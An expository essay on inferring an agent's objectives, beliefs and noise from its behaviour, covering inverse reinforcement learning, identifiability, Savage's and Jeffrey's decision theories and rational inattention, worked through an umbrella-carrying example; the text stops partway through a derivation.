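# Inferring an agent's objective, beliefs and noise together from its behaviour

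## What lies behind an action besides the objective?

Joint inference of objectives, beliefs and noise means working out from the behaviour of a person, animal or machine what it wants, what it believes, and how much randomness affects its perception and actions. An analyst cannot observe any of these directly. Economists face this problem when they estimate preferences from purchases or job choices. Neuroscientists face it when they study animals foraging on unreliable cues, and machine-learning researchers face it when they want a robot to learn a task from demonstrations because nobody can write down the goal. These fields developed their methods largely separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two traditions, one in econometrics and one in machine learning, that arrived at nearly the same equations from different starting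 points.

### One morning, step by step

A commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The state of the world is whether it will rain on her way to work, which she cannot see. Her observation is a glance at the sky through the kitchen window. Clouds are an unreliable sign of rain, and she may also misjudge how dark they are. A camera at the window could record the clouds but not her misjudgement, which is the sensory noise.

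She then combines the glance with what she expected beforehand. If she does this correctly she follows Bayes' rule, which for an observation $o$ reads

$$P(\text{rain}\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(o\mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})+P(o\mid \text{dry})\,P(\text{dry})}.$$

Suppose her prior, the probability of rain before she looks, is 0.2, and she believes that a dark sky comes before 60% of wet commutes and 35% of dry ones. Seeing a dark sky then raises her probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 0.3. She also believes that a bright patch comes before 30% of wet commutes and 55% of dry ones, so seeing one instead would lower her probability from 0.2 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.44), or 0.12. The prior and these percentages make up her internal model, which may be wrong.

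Next she chooses whether to take the umbrella. Her choice depends on her objective, which weighs the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the misery of a soaking. It also depends on decision noise, since people do not always pick what they themselves rate higher. She then acts on her choice, but motor noise can make her pick up a walking stick when she reaches for the umbrella. After seeing whether it rains that day, she starts the next morning with a slightly different prior.

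An analyst across the street sees the umbrella and, later, the weather. An experimenter in a laboratory knows more, because the experimenter sets the state of the world and the cue. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) let the analyst see both the agent's actions and its sensory observations. They state the assumption behind this, which is that the agent's uncertainty comes mostly from noise outside it, which anyone can record, and hardly at all from noise inside its senses. Even then, the analyst cannot observe the agent's belief or objective.

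The analyst's instruments also affect the recorded behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, strictly separates the environment, the objective, the mechanism of choice and the recording of data, and warns against confusing them. For example, error in a satellite position is not evidence that the traveller behaves randomly.

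### Rewards, policies and decision processes

The standard formal description of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 by which later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant to what follows. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the usual route goes through the value of each action,

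$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the most the agent can expect from $s'$ onward. The second term matters even for umbrellas. A commuter who leaves hers at the office tonight has changed tomorrow morning's options.

In an MDP the agent sees the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, removes that privilege: the agent receives only an observation $o$, with probability $O(o\mid s,a)$. Its past observations and actions then matter, but it need not store them all. As Wu and colleagues set it out, a belief $b$, meaning a probability for every possible state, summarises everything useful in that history. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$ the belief becomes

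$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, and the factor in front of it applies Bayes' rule again. The policy now maps beliefs to actions. An agent that runs this update with the wrong $P$ and $O$ will form mistaken beliefs and act sensibly on them, so an observer may think that it is foolish or that it has a different objective.

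### Running the problem backwards

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the problem for MDPs and began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. They found that there are many such functions, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but it reflects the analyst's preference and adds no information about the agent. The method has since been applied to much larger problems. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360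 million parameters to 110 million trips, and report that it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Real agents also slip, and a model of perfect choice cannot survive a single slip, because it gives every action but the best a probability of zero. Most of the literature therefore uses the softmax rule:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value times $\beta$, the inverse temperature. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that $\beta=0$ gives completely random choice and an infinite $\beta$ gives the best option every time. With two options, the formula simplifies to a function of only the difference in value multiplied by $\beta$, as in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*.

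*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the softmax formula in two ways. In the economists' version, the agent never acts randomly. Each option has a bonus that the agent knows and the analyst does not, drawn from a bell-like curve with a long right tail (the Gumbel distribution). The agent picks the option with the largest sum of value and bonus, and averaging over the bonuses gives softmax exactly. In the machine-learning version, the agent randomises deliberately because it values unpredictability itself. It chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(a)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}H(q)$, where the entropy $H(q)=-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$ measures how spread out the choices are. Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one, makes $q_a$ proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$.

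Kang proves that the two versions imply the same distribution of recorded states and actions, so nobody can tell them apart from a log of behaviour. The commuter's umbrella record looks the same whether her choice on some mornings depends on an aching shoulder or a mental coin toss. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that the versions can still lead to different behaviour when conditions change, because a hidden preference and a random lapse need not respond to a new situation in the same way.

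### Three commuters with one habit

Let carrying an umbrella cost 1 and a soaking cost $L$. A commuter who gives rain the probability $p$ expects to lose $pL$ if she leaves the umbrella at home, so without noise she takes it whenever $pL$ exceeds 1. Under softmax she takes it with probability

$$P(\text{umbrella})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(pL-1)}}.$$

Ada assigns a loss of 4 to a soaking and believes the chance of rain is 0.3. Cleo assigns a loss of 10 but believes the chance is only 0.12. Each expects to lose 1.2 without the umbrella, so for each the umbrella has an advantage of 0.2, and without noise both would always take it. If both have an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 5, the product of $\beta$ and the advantage is 1. Bea assigns a loss of 5 and, like Ada, believes the chance is 0.3. Her advantage is larger, at 0.5, but her choices are noisier, with an inverse temperature of 2, so her product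 is also 1.

All three take the umbrella on about 73 days in 100. They differ in what they want, what they believe and how reliably they act on it, but an analyst who counts umbrellas under these fixed conditions cannot tell them apart, however many days the count covers, because objective, belief and noise are confounded. The units are also arbitrary, since multiplying both costs by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. This second ambiguity is harmless and lets the analyst fix the cost of carrying at 1.

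### One likelihood for everything hidden

An analyst can estimate several hidden quantities together using the likelihood, the probability of the whole behavioural record given proposed values of those quantities. The list $\theta$ contains the unknowns, here $(L,p,\beta)$, and can include beliefs and noise levels as well as rewards. If the days are independent, the likelihood is the product of the daily probabilities $P(a_t\mid\theta)$. The analyst either finds the $\theta$ that maximises this product or uses Bayes' rule again, this time to make inferences about the agent, and combines the likelihood with a prior over $\theta$ to get a posterior.

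Hidden observations need one more step. If the analyst knows the weather but not what the agent saw, the probability of an action is an average over everything she might have seen:

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,\theta)\,\pi(a\mid b_o,\theta),$$

with $b_o$ the belief that observation $o$ produces. Give Ada the sky-reading habits from above, suppose they match the real sky, and let the remaining 10% of mornings be uninformative and leave her at 0.2. She takes the umbrella on 73% of dark mornings, 27% of uninformative ones and 7% of bright ones. Someone who records only umbrellas and rain will find it with her on 49% of wet days and 32% of dry days. Much of that apparent dithering comes from the sky.

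Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this to an agent walking through a small grid of restaurants. Their $\theta$ contained the agent's utilities, its prior belief, its softmax noise and a description of how it discounts the future. In one episode, the agent takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. It may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, wandering at random, or heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. The posterior left more than one explanation open and showed how the unknowns depended on each other. If the agent strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the route fitted best when it also liked noodles a lot, but without that belief, its liking for noodles didn't affect the fit. I think an honest analyst would report the whole posterior, not only its peak.

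### What unlimited data would settle

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable if different values of its parameters $\theta$ always imply different probability distributions $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ over the data. If two values imply the same distribution, they are observationally equivalent, and we cannot use the data to choose between them. The paper's example is the curve $\theta_1e^{\theta_2x+\theta_3}$, in which $\theta_1$ and $e^{\theta_3}$ appear only as a product, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other. The probability $p$ and loss $L$ in the term $pL$ have the same problem.

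This is identifiability in principle, which modellers usually call structural identifiability. When it fails, more data of the same kind cannot fix the problem, as *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) stresses, though a different experiment sometimes can. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) argues that identifiability in studies of human behaviour depends on both the candidate models and the disturbances the experimenter applies, and that even an infinite dataset cannot distinguish the candidates if none of those disturbances makes them behave differently.

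The commuters show both outcomes. Suppose the analyst watches them under varying weather forecasts. Ada and Bea believe each forecast. Cleo thinks forecasters exaggerate and takes the true probability to be two-fifths of the announced one, which is how she got from 0.3 to 0.12.

| Forecast chance of rain | Ada: umbrella days in 100 | Bea: umbrella days in 100 | Cleo: umbrella days in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
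| 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 27 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 95 | 99 |

Bea's behaviour differs from the others' most clearly on the driest days, when an umbrella is useless and only noise would make her carry one. Ada and Cleo match in every row, and would match in any row we added, because two-fifths of 10 is 4. Varying the forecast therefore separates noise from belief and objective, but doesn't separate belief from objective.

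Identifiability in practice is stricter, because it requires the analyst to estimate the quantity precisely from a finite and noisy record. Suppose the forecasts had always been either 0.28 or 0.32. Ada would take the umbrella on 65 days in 100 at the lower forecast and 80 at the higher, and Bea on 69 and 77. The analyst could still distinguish them in principle, but would want several hundred days at each forecast before trusting a gap that small. Preston and colleagues describe how to see the difference between the two kinds of identifiability on a plot. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best likelihood achieved. If the top of the curve is perfectly flat, the parameter is unidentifiable in principle, whereas a gently rounded top means only that the data are weak.

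A cruder and very common check is parameter recovery. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it in four steps: fit the model to real participants, simulate new behaviour from the fitted values, fit the model again to the simulated behaviour, and compare the two sets of estimates. Many researchers skip the first step and simulate from parameter values they choose themselves. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports such a test with 200 simulated agents, each making 200 choices, and finds high correlations between the true and estimated parameters.

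The problem this kind of check looks for occurred in the experiment behind *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*. Because the outcomes were deterministic, the participants' learning rate and softmax temperature traded off so closely that the researchers could not estimate both. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone, then repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20 to see whether their conclusions depended on the choice.

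Good recovery on simulated agents is only limited evidence that the method works on real ones, because the analyst built the simulated agents to follow the model. If real agents work differently, which statisticians call misspecification, the method can pass the recovery test perfectly and still give wrong results for people.

### When the analyst assumes the agent knows

The most common misspecification concerns the agent's beliefs. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's probabilities equal the true ones. The assumption is attractive because it removes many unknowns. In Rawat and Rust's example with ten states and three actions, a policy supplies 20 free numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it come to 321. Under rational expectations, the analyst can estimate the beliefs from records of what actually happened, which removes 300 unknowns.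 Some ambiguity in the reward remains even then, through what the literature calls reward shaping. The assumption may be close to true for a decision that people make daily with prompt feedback, but Rawat and Rust still call it a strong one.

A wrong assumption about an agent's beliefs leads to errors in the inferred objective. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the walker knew it was closed concludes that he wanted the walk. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

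Suppose it rains on 30% of days. An analyst who assumes that Cleo knows this will estimate her loss from a soaking as 4, when it is actually 10. The estimate fits her behaviour perfectly until someone persuades her that the forecasters are right. She then starts carrying the umbrella almost every day, and the analyst, who expected no change, can't explain it. The error is worse if an analyst assumes that Ada knows each morning whether it will rain. Her rates of carrying an umbrella, 49% on wet days and 32% on dry days, then fit exactly with an inverse temperature of 0.75 and a loss of 0.93 from a soaking. The analyst concludes that she would slightly rather get wet than carry an umbrella, when she actually minds a soaking four times as much as carrying one.

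An agent's beliefs also change while the analyst is observing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes the human is approximately optimal, but a person still learning how an environment works is not. The method then treats her early mistakes as evidence about what she wants. They derive guarantees for some preference-learning methods when the learner improves in a regular way, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

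## Can choices alone separate what someone believes from what they want?

Ada and Cleo took their umbrellas equally often under every forecast, but a side bet could show that their beliefs about rain differ. An experimenter offers each of them a choice between 20 dollars if it rains tomorrow and 20 dollars if a spun wheel stops on red, then enlarges the red part until she has no preference. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, Ada reaches that point when red covers 30% of the wheel, and Cleo when it covers 12%. Cleo's strong dislike of getting soaked doesn't affect her answer, because both bets offer the same prize and it has nothing to do with getting wet.

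Decision theorists turned this idea into exact methods for measuring beliefs and utilities. These methods mostly ignore decision noise and assume that the analyst knows the agent's preference between any two options, which is far more than any real record of behaviour contains. If beliefs and utilities are still confounded under these assumptions, more or cleaner choice data could not separate them.

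### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, described a method for separating beliefs from desires using choices alone in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). What someone will stake on rain depends both on how probable she thinks rain is and on how much she values the stakes, so the analyst seems to need her utilities to measure her beliefs and her beliefs to measure her utilities. Ramsey avoided this circularity by using one proposition whose probability he could establish while knowing almost nothing about her utilities.

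That proposition has to be ethically neutral, which means that the agent does not care in itself whether it is true. Let $p$ be the proposition that a coin tossed in a distant town lands heads. Suppose she prefers a weekend by the sea next month, $w$, to a new kettle, $k$. The analyst offers her "$w$ if $p$, $k$ otherwise" or "$k$ if $p$, $w$ otherwise". If she is indifferent, and $P$ is her probability for $p$, then

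$$P\,u(w)+(1-P)\,u(k)=P\,u(k)+(1-P)\,u(w),$$

which rearranges to $(2P-1)(u(w)-u(k))=0$. She likes the weekend better, so the second factor is not zero and $P$ must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* restate this step and point out that it presupposes that her probabilities for $p$ and its negation add up to one. The method measures the beliefs of someone whose beliefs already have that form.

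The analyst can then use the coin to scale her utilities. The analyst assigns 100 to the weekend and 0 to the kettle, though the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If she is indifferent between a concert ticket for certain and "weekend if $p$, kettle otherwise", the ticket is worth 50. Something halfway between the ticket and the kettle is worth 25, and the analyst can keep halving intervals in this way. More generally, if she is indifferent between "$A$ if $p$, $D$ otherwise" and "$B$ if $p$, $C$ otherwise", then the utility of $A$ exceeds that of $B$ by as much as the utility of $C$ exceeds that of $D$.

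With the utilities in hand, the analyst can measure any other belief. Let $q$ be rain tomorrow, and find an outcome $x$ that she values exactly as much as "weekend if $q$, kettle otherwise". Then

$$P(q)=\frac{u(x)-u(k)}{u(w)-u(k)}.$$

If $x$ stands at 30 on the scale, she gives rain a probability of 0.3.

The last step is a problem because a commuter cares whether it rains tomorrow, so rain is not ethically neutral for her. Ramsey saw this and added in a footnote that the outcomes must now include whether $q$ is true. The prize therefore becomes "a weekend by the sea next month, and rain tomorrow". To place that prize on the scale, the analyst needs to know her attitude to a gamble in which a distant coin toss decides whether it rains here, and nobody can offer her such a gamble. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) doubts that methods like Ramsey's avoid the difficulty. The analyst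 cannot even ask whether an outcome's value changes between states unless the outcome can occur in more than one of them, and even then the question stays open.

### Savage's theorem and what its uniqueness depends on

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the most influential version of the betting approach. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, an act is a function $f$ that assigns a consequence $f(s)$ to every state $s$ of the world, and the agent ranks all such functions. Savage measures beliefs before utilities. In his example, a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and an experimenter promises him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The experimenter also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, because the dollar's value to the man might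 otherwise depend on whether he still had good eggs to eat.

Savage needs several postulates to get from such comparisons to numbers. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, changing that shared consequence must not change which act the agent prefers. Which event he would rather stake a prize on must not depend on the prize. Learning that an event has happened must not reverse his preference between two consequences. Finally, whenever he thinks $C$ more probable than $B$, he must be able to divide the world, for instance by a long enough run of coin tosses, into pieces so small that $B$ together with any one of them is still less probable than $C$. These pieces work like the marks on a ruler, turning his ordering of events into a numerical probability.

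From these and two more technical postulates Savage proves that the agent prefers acts with a higher expected utility,

$$\int u(f(s))\,dP(s),$$

where $u$ is unique apart from its zero and unit, and $P$ is unique outright. That looks like a complete answer to the question of this section. But $P$ is unique only if $u$ depends on the consequence and never on the state in which the agent receives it.

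Take two states and an agent with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 and the same utility $u$ in both. Compare her with an agent whose probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and for whom every consequence has a utility of $0.75u$ in the first state and $1.5u$ in the second. For any act,

$$\tfrac12u(f(1))+\tfrac12u(f(2))=\tfrac23\cdot0.75\,u(f(1))+\tfrac13\cdot1.5\,u(f(2)),$$

so the two agents rank all acts identically. As Baccelli notes, the trick is general when the number of states is finite. Pick any positive number $a(s)$ for each state, divide the utilities in that state by $a(s)$, multiply its probability by $a(s)$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The ranking survives every such change. All that the agent's preferences then reveal about her beliefs is that she gives some probability to any state in which she cares what she gets.

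Watching her learn doesn't help either. Suppose both agents see something that each thinks three times as likely in the second state as in the first. The probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 become 1/4 and 3/4, while 2/3 and 1/3 become 2/5 and 3/5. Multiplying 2/5 by 0.75 and 3/5 by 1.5 gives 0.3 and 0.9, the same one-to-three ratio as 1/4 and 3/4, so the two agents still agree on every act. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to replace their beliefs with a known probability, as someone did with Cleo by persuading her to trust the forecasters.

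Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990) that the assumption of a constant utility can itself be ambiguous. Their example uses two currencies. With simpler figures than theirs, suppose that a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and that the agent is indifferent between one dollar in the first case and one dollar in the second. An analyst who takes the value of a dollar to be constant concludes that she thinks the two exchange rates equally probable. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so an analyst who takes the value of a yen to be constant gets probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both can apply the same theorem to the same preferences, and each finds a utility that does not vary with the state.

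### Mr Smith bets on his wife's operation

The best-known example in this literature comes from a private letter by the economist Robert Aumann, later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the result. If she lives, $x$ dollars will have a utility of $x$ for him. Baccelli works through four ways her death might change this utility.

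| If she dies, Mr Smith would be | Utility of $x$ dollars if she dies | His actual probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | No consistent order of probability |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 2/3 | Her death is less probable than an impossible event |
| Devastated | constant | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | She lives with probability 2/3 |

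The cautious husband breaks the rule that the size of a prize must not affect which event he bets on. Suppose he can bet either on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 1/2, or on her survival combined with a one-in-five draw from an urn, which has a probability of 1/10. With a prize of 100 dollars, the first bet is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}=5$ to him and the second is worth $\tfrac1{10}\cdot100=10$, so he chooses the second. With a prize of 9 dollars, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he chooses the first. The ascetic husband breaks a different rule, because he prefers more money to less overall but would prefer less if he knew that she had died. In both cases, the analyst can at least tell from the husband's choices that something is wrong.

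The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates. A 100-dollar bet on survival is worth 50 to the downhearted husband and the same bet on death is worth 25, so he bets as if survival were twice as probable as death. The analyst therefore reports a survival probability of 2/3 to Mrs Smith, and nothing in the bets shows that the surgeon's real opinion is 1/2. This failure is the more worrying one, and I don't think any test of consistency could detect it.

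Savage answered that the example misdescribes the consequences. Mr Smith receives either "50 dollars and my wife has died" or "50 dollars and my wife is alive", and these may have different utilities. He had treated a milder case the same way in his book. Someone choosing between a tennis racket and a bathing suit for a picnic might change his mind on learning that there is no water nearby. But the true consequences are a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while his friends swim, and his preference between those need not change. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem requires preferences over all functions from states to consequences. After the redescription, these functions include an act that yields "50 dollars and my wife is alive" in the states in which she dies. The redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists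 routinely assume that the value of money depends on health.

### Getting the belief back

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed collecting a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify the chance of each state. Mr Smith is asked to imagine that his wife has an even chance of surviving. One lottery pays him 50 dollars if she lives and nothing if she dies, and the other pays nothing if she lives and 100 dollars if she dies. The downhearted husband is indifferent between them. Because both lotteries fix her chance of survival at one half, his choice doesn't depend on his own estimate of that chance or on how bad her death would be in itself. The analyst can therefore infer that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. His real bets gave a dollar twice as much weight if she lives as if she dies. The difference in the value of money explains that whole ratio, so his probabilities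 are 1/2 and 1/2.

The method also helps with Mr Smith, the devastated husband, though it cannot measure his belief. If his preferences over the imagined lotteries show that money means nothing to him when his wife dies, the analyst knows that he refuses to bet on her death because he is indifferent to the money, and not necessarily because he is confident she will live. Baccelli objects that these preferences are no longer choices. Mr Smith could perhaps say what he would choose if he thought she had an even chance of surviving. But the theorem also requires him to compare a lottery in which she has a 90% chance with one in which she has a 40% chance, evaluating each as if he held the belief it describes, and nobody chooses between options while holding two conflicting beliefs. Baccelli accepts this departure from choice and argues that every complete solution needs something like it. Savage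 distrusted asking people how probable they find something, though he was happier to ask what they would do.

Jacques Drèze's method stays closer to behaviour. It applies to agents who can influence which state occurs. If someone offers an archer 100 dollars for missing a target, he has a reason to miss, so the bet no longer measures his confidence. But his effort shows which result he prefers. The analyst can look for a pair of payments, one for a hit and one for a miss, at which the archer no longer tries to bring about either result. The two results then have equal utility. A second, more generous pair that also leaves him indifferent raises his utility by the same amount in both states, and the odds at which he will trade one increase for the other reveal his probabilities. The method fails for Mr Smith and for an economist forecasting a recession, because neither can influence the outcome.

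Some theorists give up on separating beliefs from desires and estimate only the product of probability and utility for each state and consequence. These products predict all of a person's bets, but they are useless to someone who wants to know how likely that person thinks each state is.

### Probability and desirability in one ordering

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids Savage's impossible acts by abolishing the division into acts, states and consequences. The agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. "It rains and I have my umbrella" is a proposition, and so is "I take my umbrella". The desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways in which it could be true, so for incompatible $A$ and $B$

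$$\mathrm{des}(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A)+P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved when an ordering of propositions has such a representation, and how far the ordering fixes it. Usually it fixes neither $P$ nor desirability. Set the desirability of a certain truth, which is no news at all, to zero. Then for any sufficiently small number $c$ the agent's ordering is equally compatible with

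$$P'(A)=P(A)\,(1+c\,\mathrm{des}(A)),\qquad \mathrm{des}'(A)=\frac{\mathrm{des}(A)}{1+c\,\mathrm{des}(A)}.$$

The new desirability rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking stays the same. The product of probability and desirability doesn't change, so the averaging rule still holds.

Suppose that rain and dry weather each have a probability of 1/2, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. With $c=1/3$, dry weather gets a probability of 2/3 and a desirability of 0.75, and rain gets 1/3 and −1.5. An agent who thinks the two equally probable and one who thinks dry weather twice as probable can therefore have the same preferences among propositions. In Savage's framework, the analyst could restore uniqueness by assuming that utility is constant across states, but Jeffrey's has no separate consequences whose utility could be constant. The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no limit in either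 direction, because any $c$ other than zero would then make some probability negative. It also disappears if the analyst has direct evidence of which propositions the agent finds more probable, which is how James Joyce repaired the theory in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). An ordinary record of choices does not contain the information needed for either repair.

### Charity, and whether there is anything left to find

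Philosophers faced a harder version of this problem, because they also wanted to work out what a stranger's words mean. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour, but as the preceding examples show, far too many combinations do. Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, by which we should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life and had his evidence. Donald Davidson's version, in a 1973 essay with the same title, began with language. He held that we should interpret a speaker's sentences so that she is right, by our own standards, as often as is plausible. He later combined this with Jeffrey's theory and started instead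 from a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true.

Charity settles the case of Mr Smith. If about half of such operations succeed, and he has seen the figures, he probably believes that his wife has an even chance, and his lopsided bets reflect how her death would affect him. Charity about beliefs resembles the economists' assumption of rational expectations, and it misjudges Cleo's loss from a soaking in the same way. If most commuters put that loss at 10, as she does, charity about her desires gives the right answer, and the two halves of Lewis's principle conflict. Lewis doesn't say how to weigh a strange belief against a strange desire. Richard Grandy objected to Davidson's view in 1973 that an interpreter who maximises agreement will credit people with true beliefs that they had no way of forming. He preferred to attribute the mistakes that we would have made ourselves, which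 brings his principle close to Lewis's.

A more radical reply is that beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation of a person attributes to her, so if two interpretations are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. Davidson compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis, however, held that a proof of two perfect but different solutions would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Philosophers have since debated whether the best interpretation also determines what language models believe and want.

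The comparison with temperature is right about the zero and unit of utility, but I find it hard to accept for Mr Smith's beliefs. If he gives his wife an even chance of surviving, he will presumably give the same chance to a stranger with the same condition, whose death would not change what money means to him. If he gives her 2/3, he will be more optimistic about the stranger as well. A defender of the view can answer that the best interpretation must cover everything he is disposed to do, including his behaviour towards strangers. This is fair, but it concedes that the original bets left out something real about his beliefs. It is still disputed whether different interpretations could fit equally well once every disposition had been counted. Baccelli regards the assumption that utility is constant across states as partly a metaphysical commitment, because no preference could confirm it.

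### When the analyst also sees the true state

So far the analyst has known what the agent prefers but not how well she perceives the world. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that standard choice data conflate utility and perception. Someone who passes over the better of two products may prefer the other one or may not have looked properly. Savage had noticed that thinking takes effort. A person might bet on one of two eggs when the stake is a penny and on the other when it is a dollar, because a penny isn't worth much thought. He dealt with this by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", and suspected that a formal treatment would end in a regress.

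Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give such a treatment by changing the data. Their analyst records how often the agent takes each action in each true state, $P(a\mid s)$, and knows the agent's prior $\mu(s)$ and utilities $u(a,s)$, both of which the experimenter sets in an experiment. The analyst does not know what information the agent gathered or what it cost. Caplin and Dean give two conditions that both hold if and only if some combination of information and information cost would make the recorded choices optimal.

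The first, "no improving action switches", covers her use of whatever she learned. If she takes action $a$ on some occasions, she must not be able to do better by taking another action $b$ on all of those occasions:

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]\ge 0.$$

Ada's umbrella record is a case with two states and two actions. It rains on 20% of her days. Carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 1, and getting soaked lowers it by 4. She carried the umbrella on 49% of wet days and 32% of dry ones. On the days when she took it, leaving it at home would have made her worse off by 3 if it was wet and better off by 1 if it was dry. Weighted by how often each case occurred, the net loss from switching is $0.2\cdot0.49\cdot3-0.8\cdot0.32\cdot1=0.294-0.256$, or 0.038. For the days when she left it at home, the net loss from taking it instead is $-0.2\cdot0.51\cdot3+0.8\cdot0.68\cdot1=0.238$.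 Both are positive, so her record passes the test. Had she carried it on 45% of dry days, the first sum would have been −0.066. She would then have done better to leave the umbrella at home every time she took it, so no assumption about what she saw could have made her choices optimal for these utilities.

The record also sets a minimum on what she knew. It rained on 28% of the days on which she carried the umbrella and on 16% of the others. In their appendix, Caplin and Dean prove that any information that could produce such a record is at least as informative as the information the analyst reads from it. Ada therefore knew at least as much as her actions show, and in fact she knew more.

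If the analyst knows Ada's prior but not her loss from a soaking, the same inequalities put the loss between about 3.6 and 6.3. This range excludes 0.93, the estimate an analyst gets by assuming that Ada knows each morning whether it will rain. But the condition attributes all her inconsistency to imperfect information. Her choices also contain decision noise, and an agent with more of it could violate the condition even if her beliefs and objective were sensible.

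"No improving attention cycles", the other condition, compares several decisions. Let $G(A,\pi)$ be the best expected payoff in decision $A$ with information $\pi$, and let $K(\pi)$ be the cost of that information. If the agent chose $\pi_A$ for decision $A$ and $\pi_B$ for decision $B$, then

$$G(A,\pi_A)-K(\pi_A)\ge G(A,\pi_B)-K(\pi_B),$$

and the same holds with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. When the analyst adds the two inequalities, the unknown costs cancel:

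$$G(A,\pi_A)+G(B,\pi_B)\ge G(A,\pi_B)+G(B,\pi_A).$$

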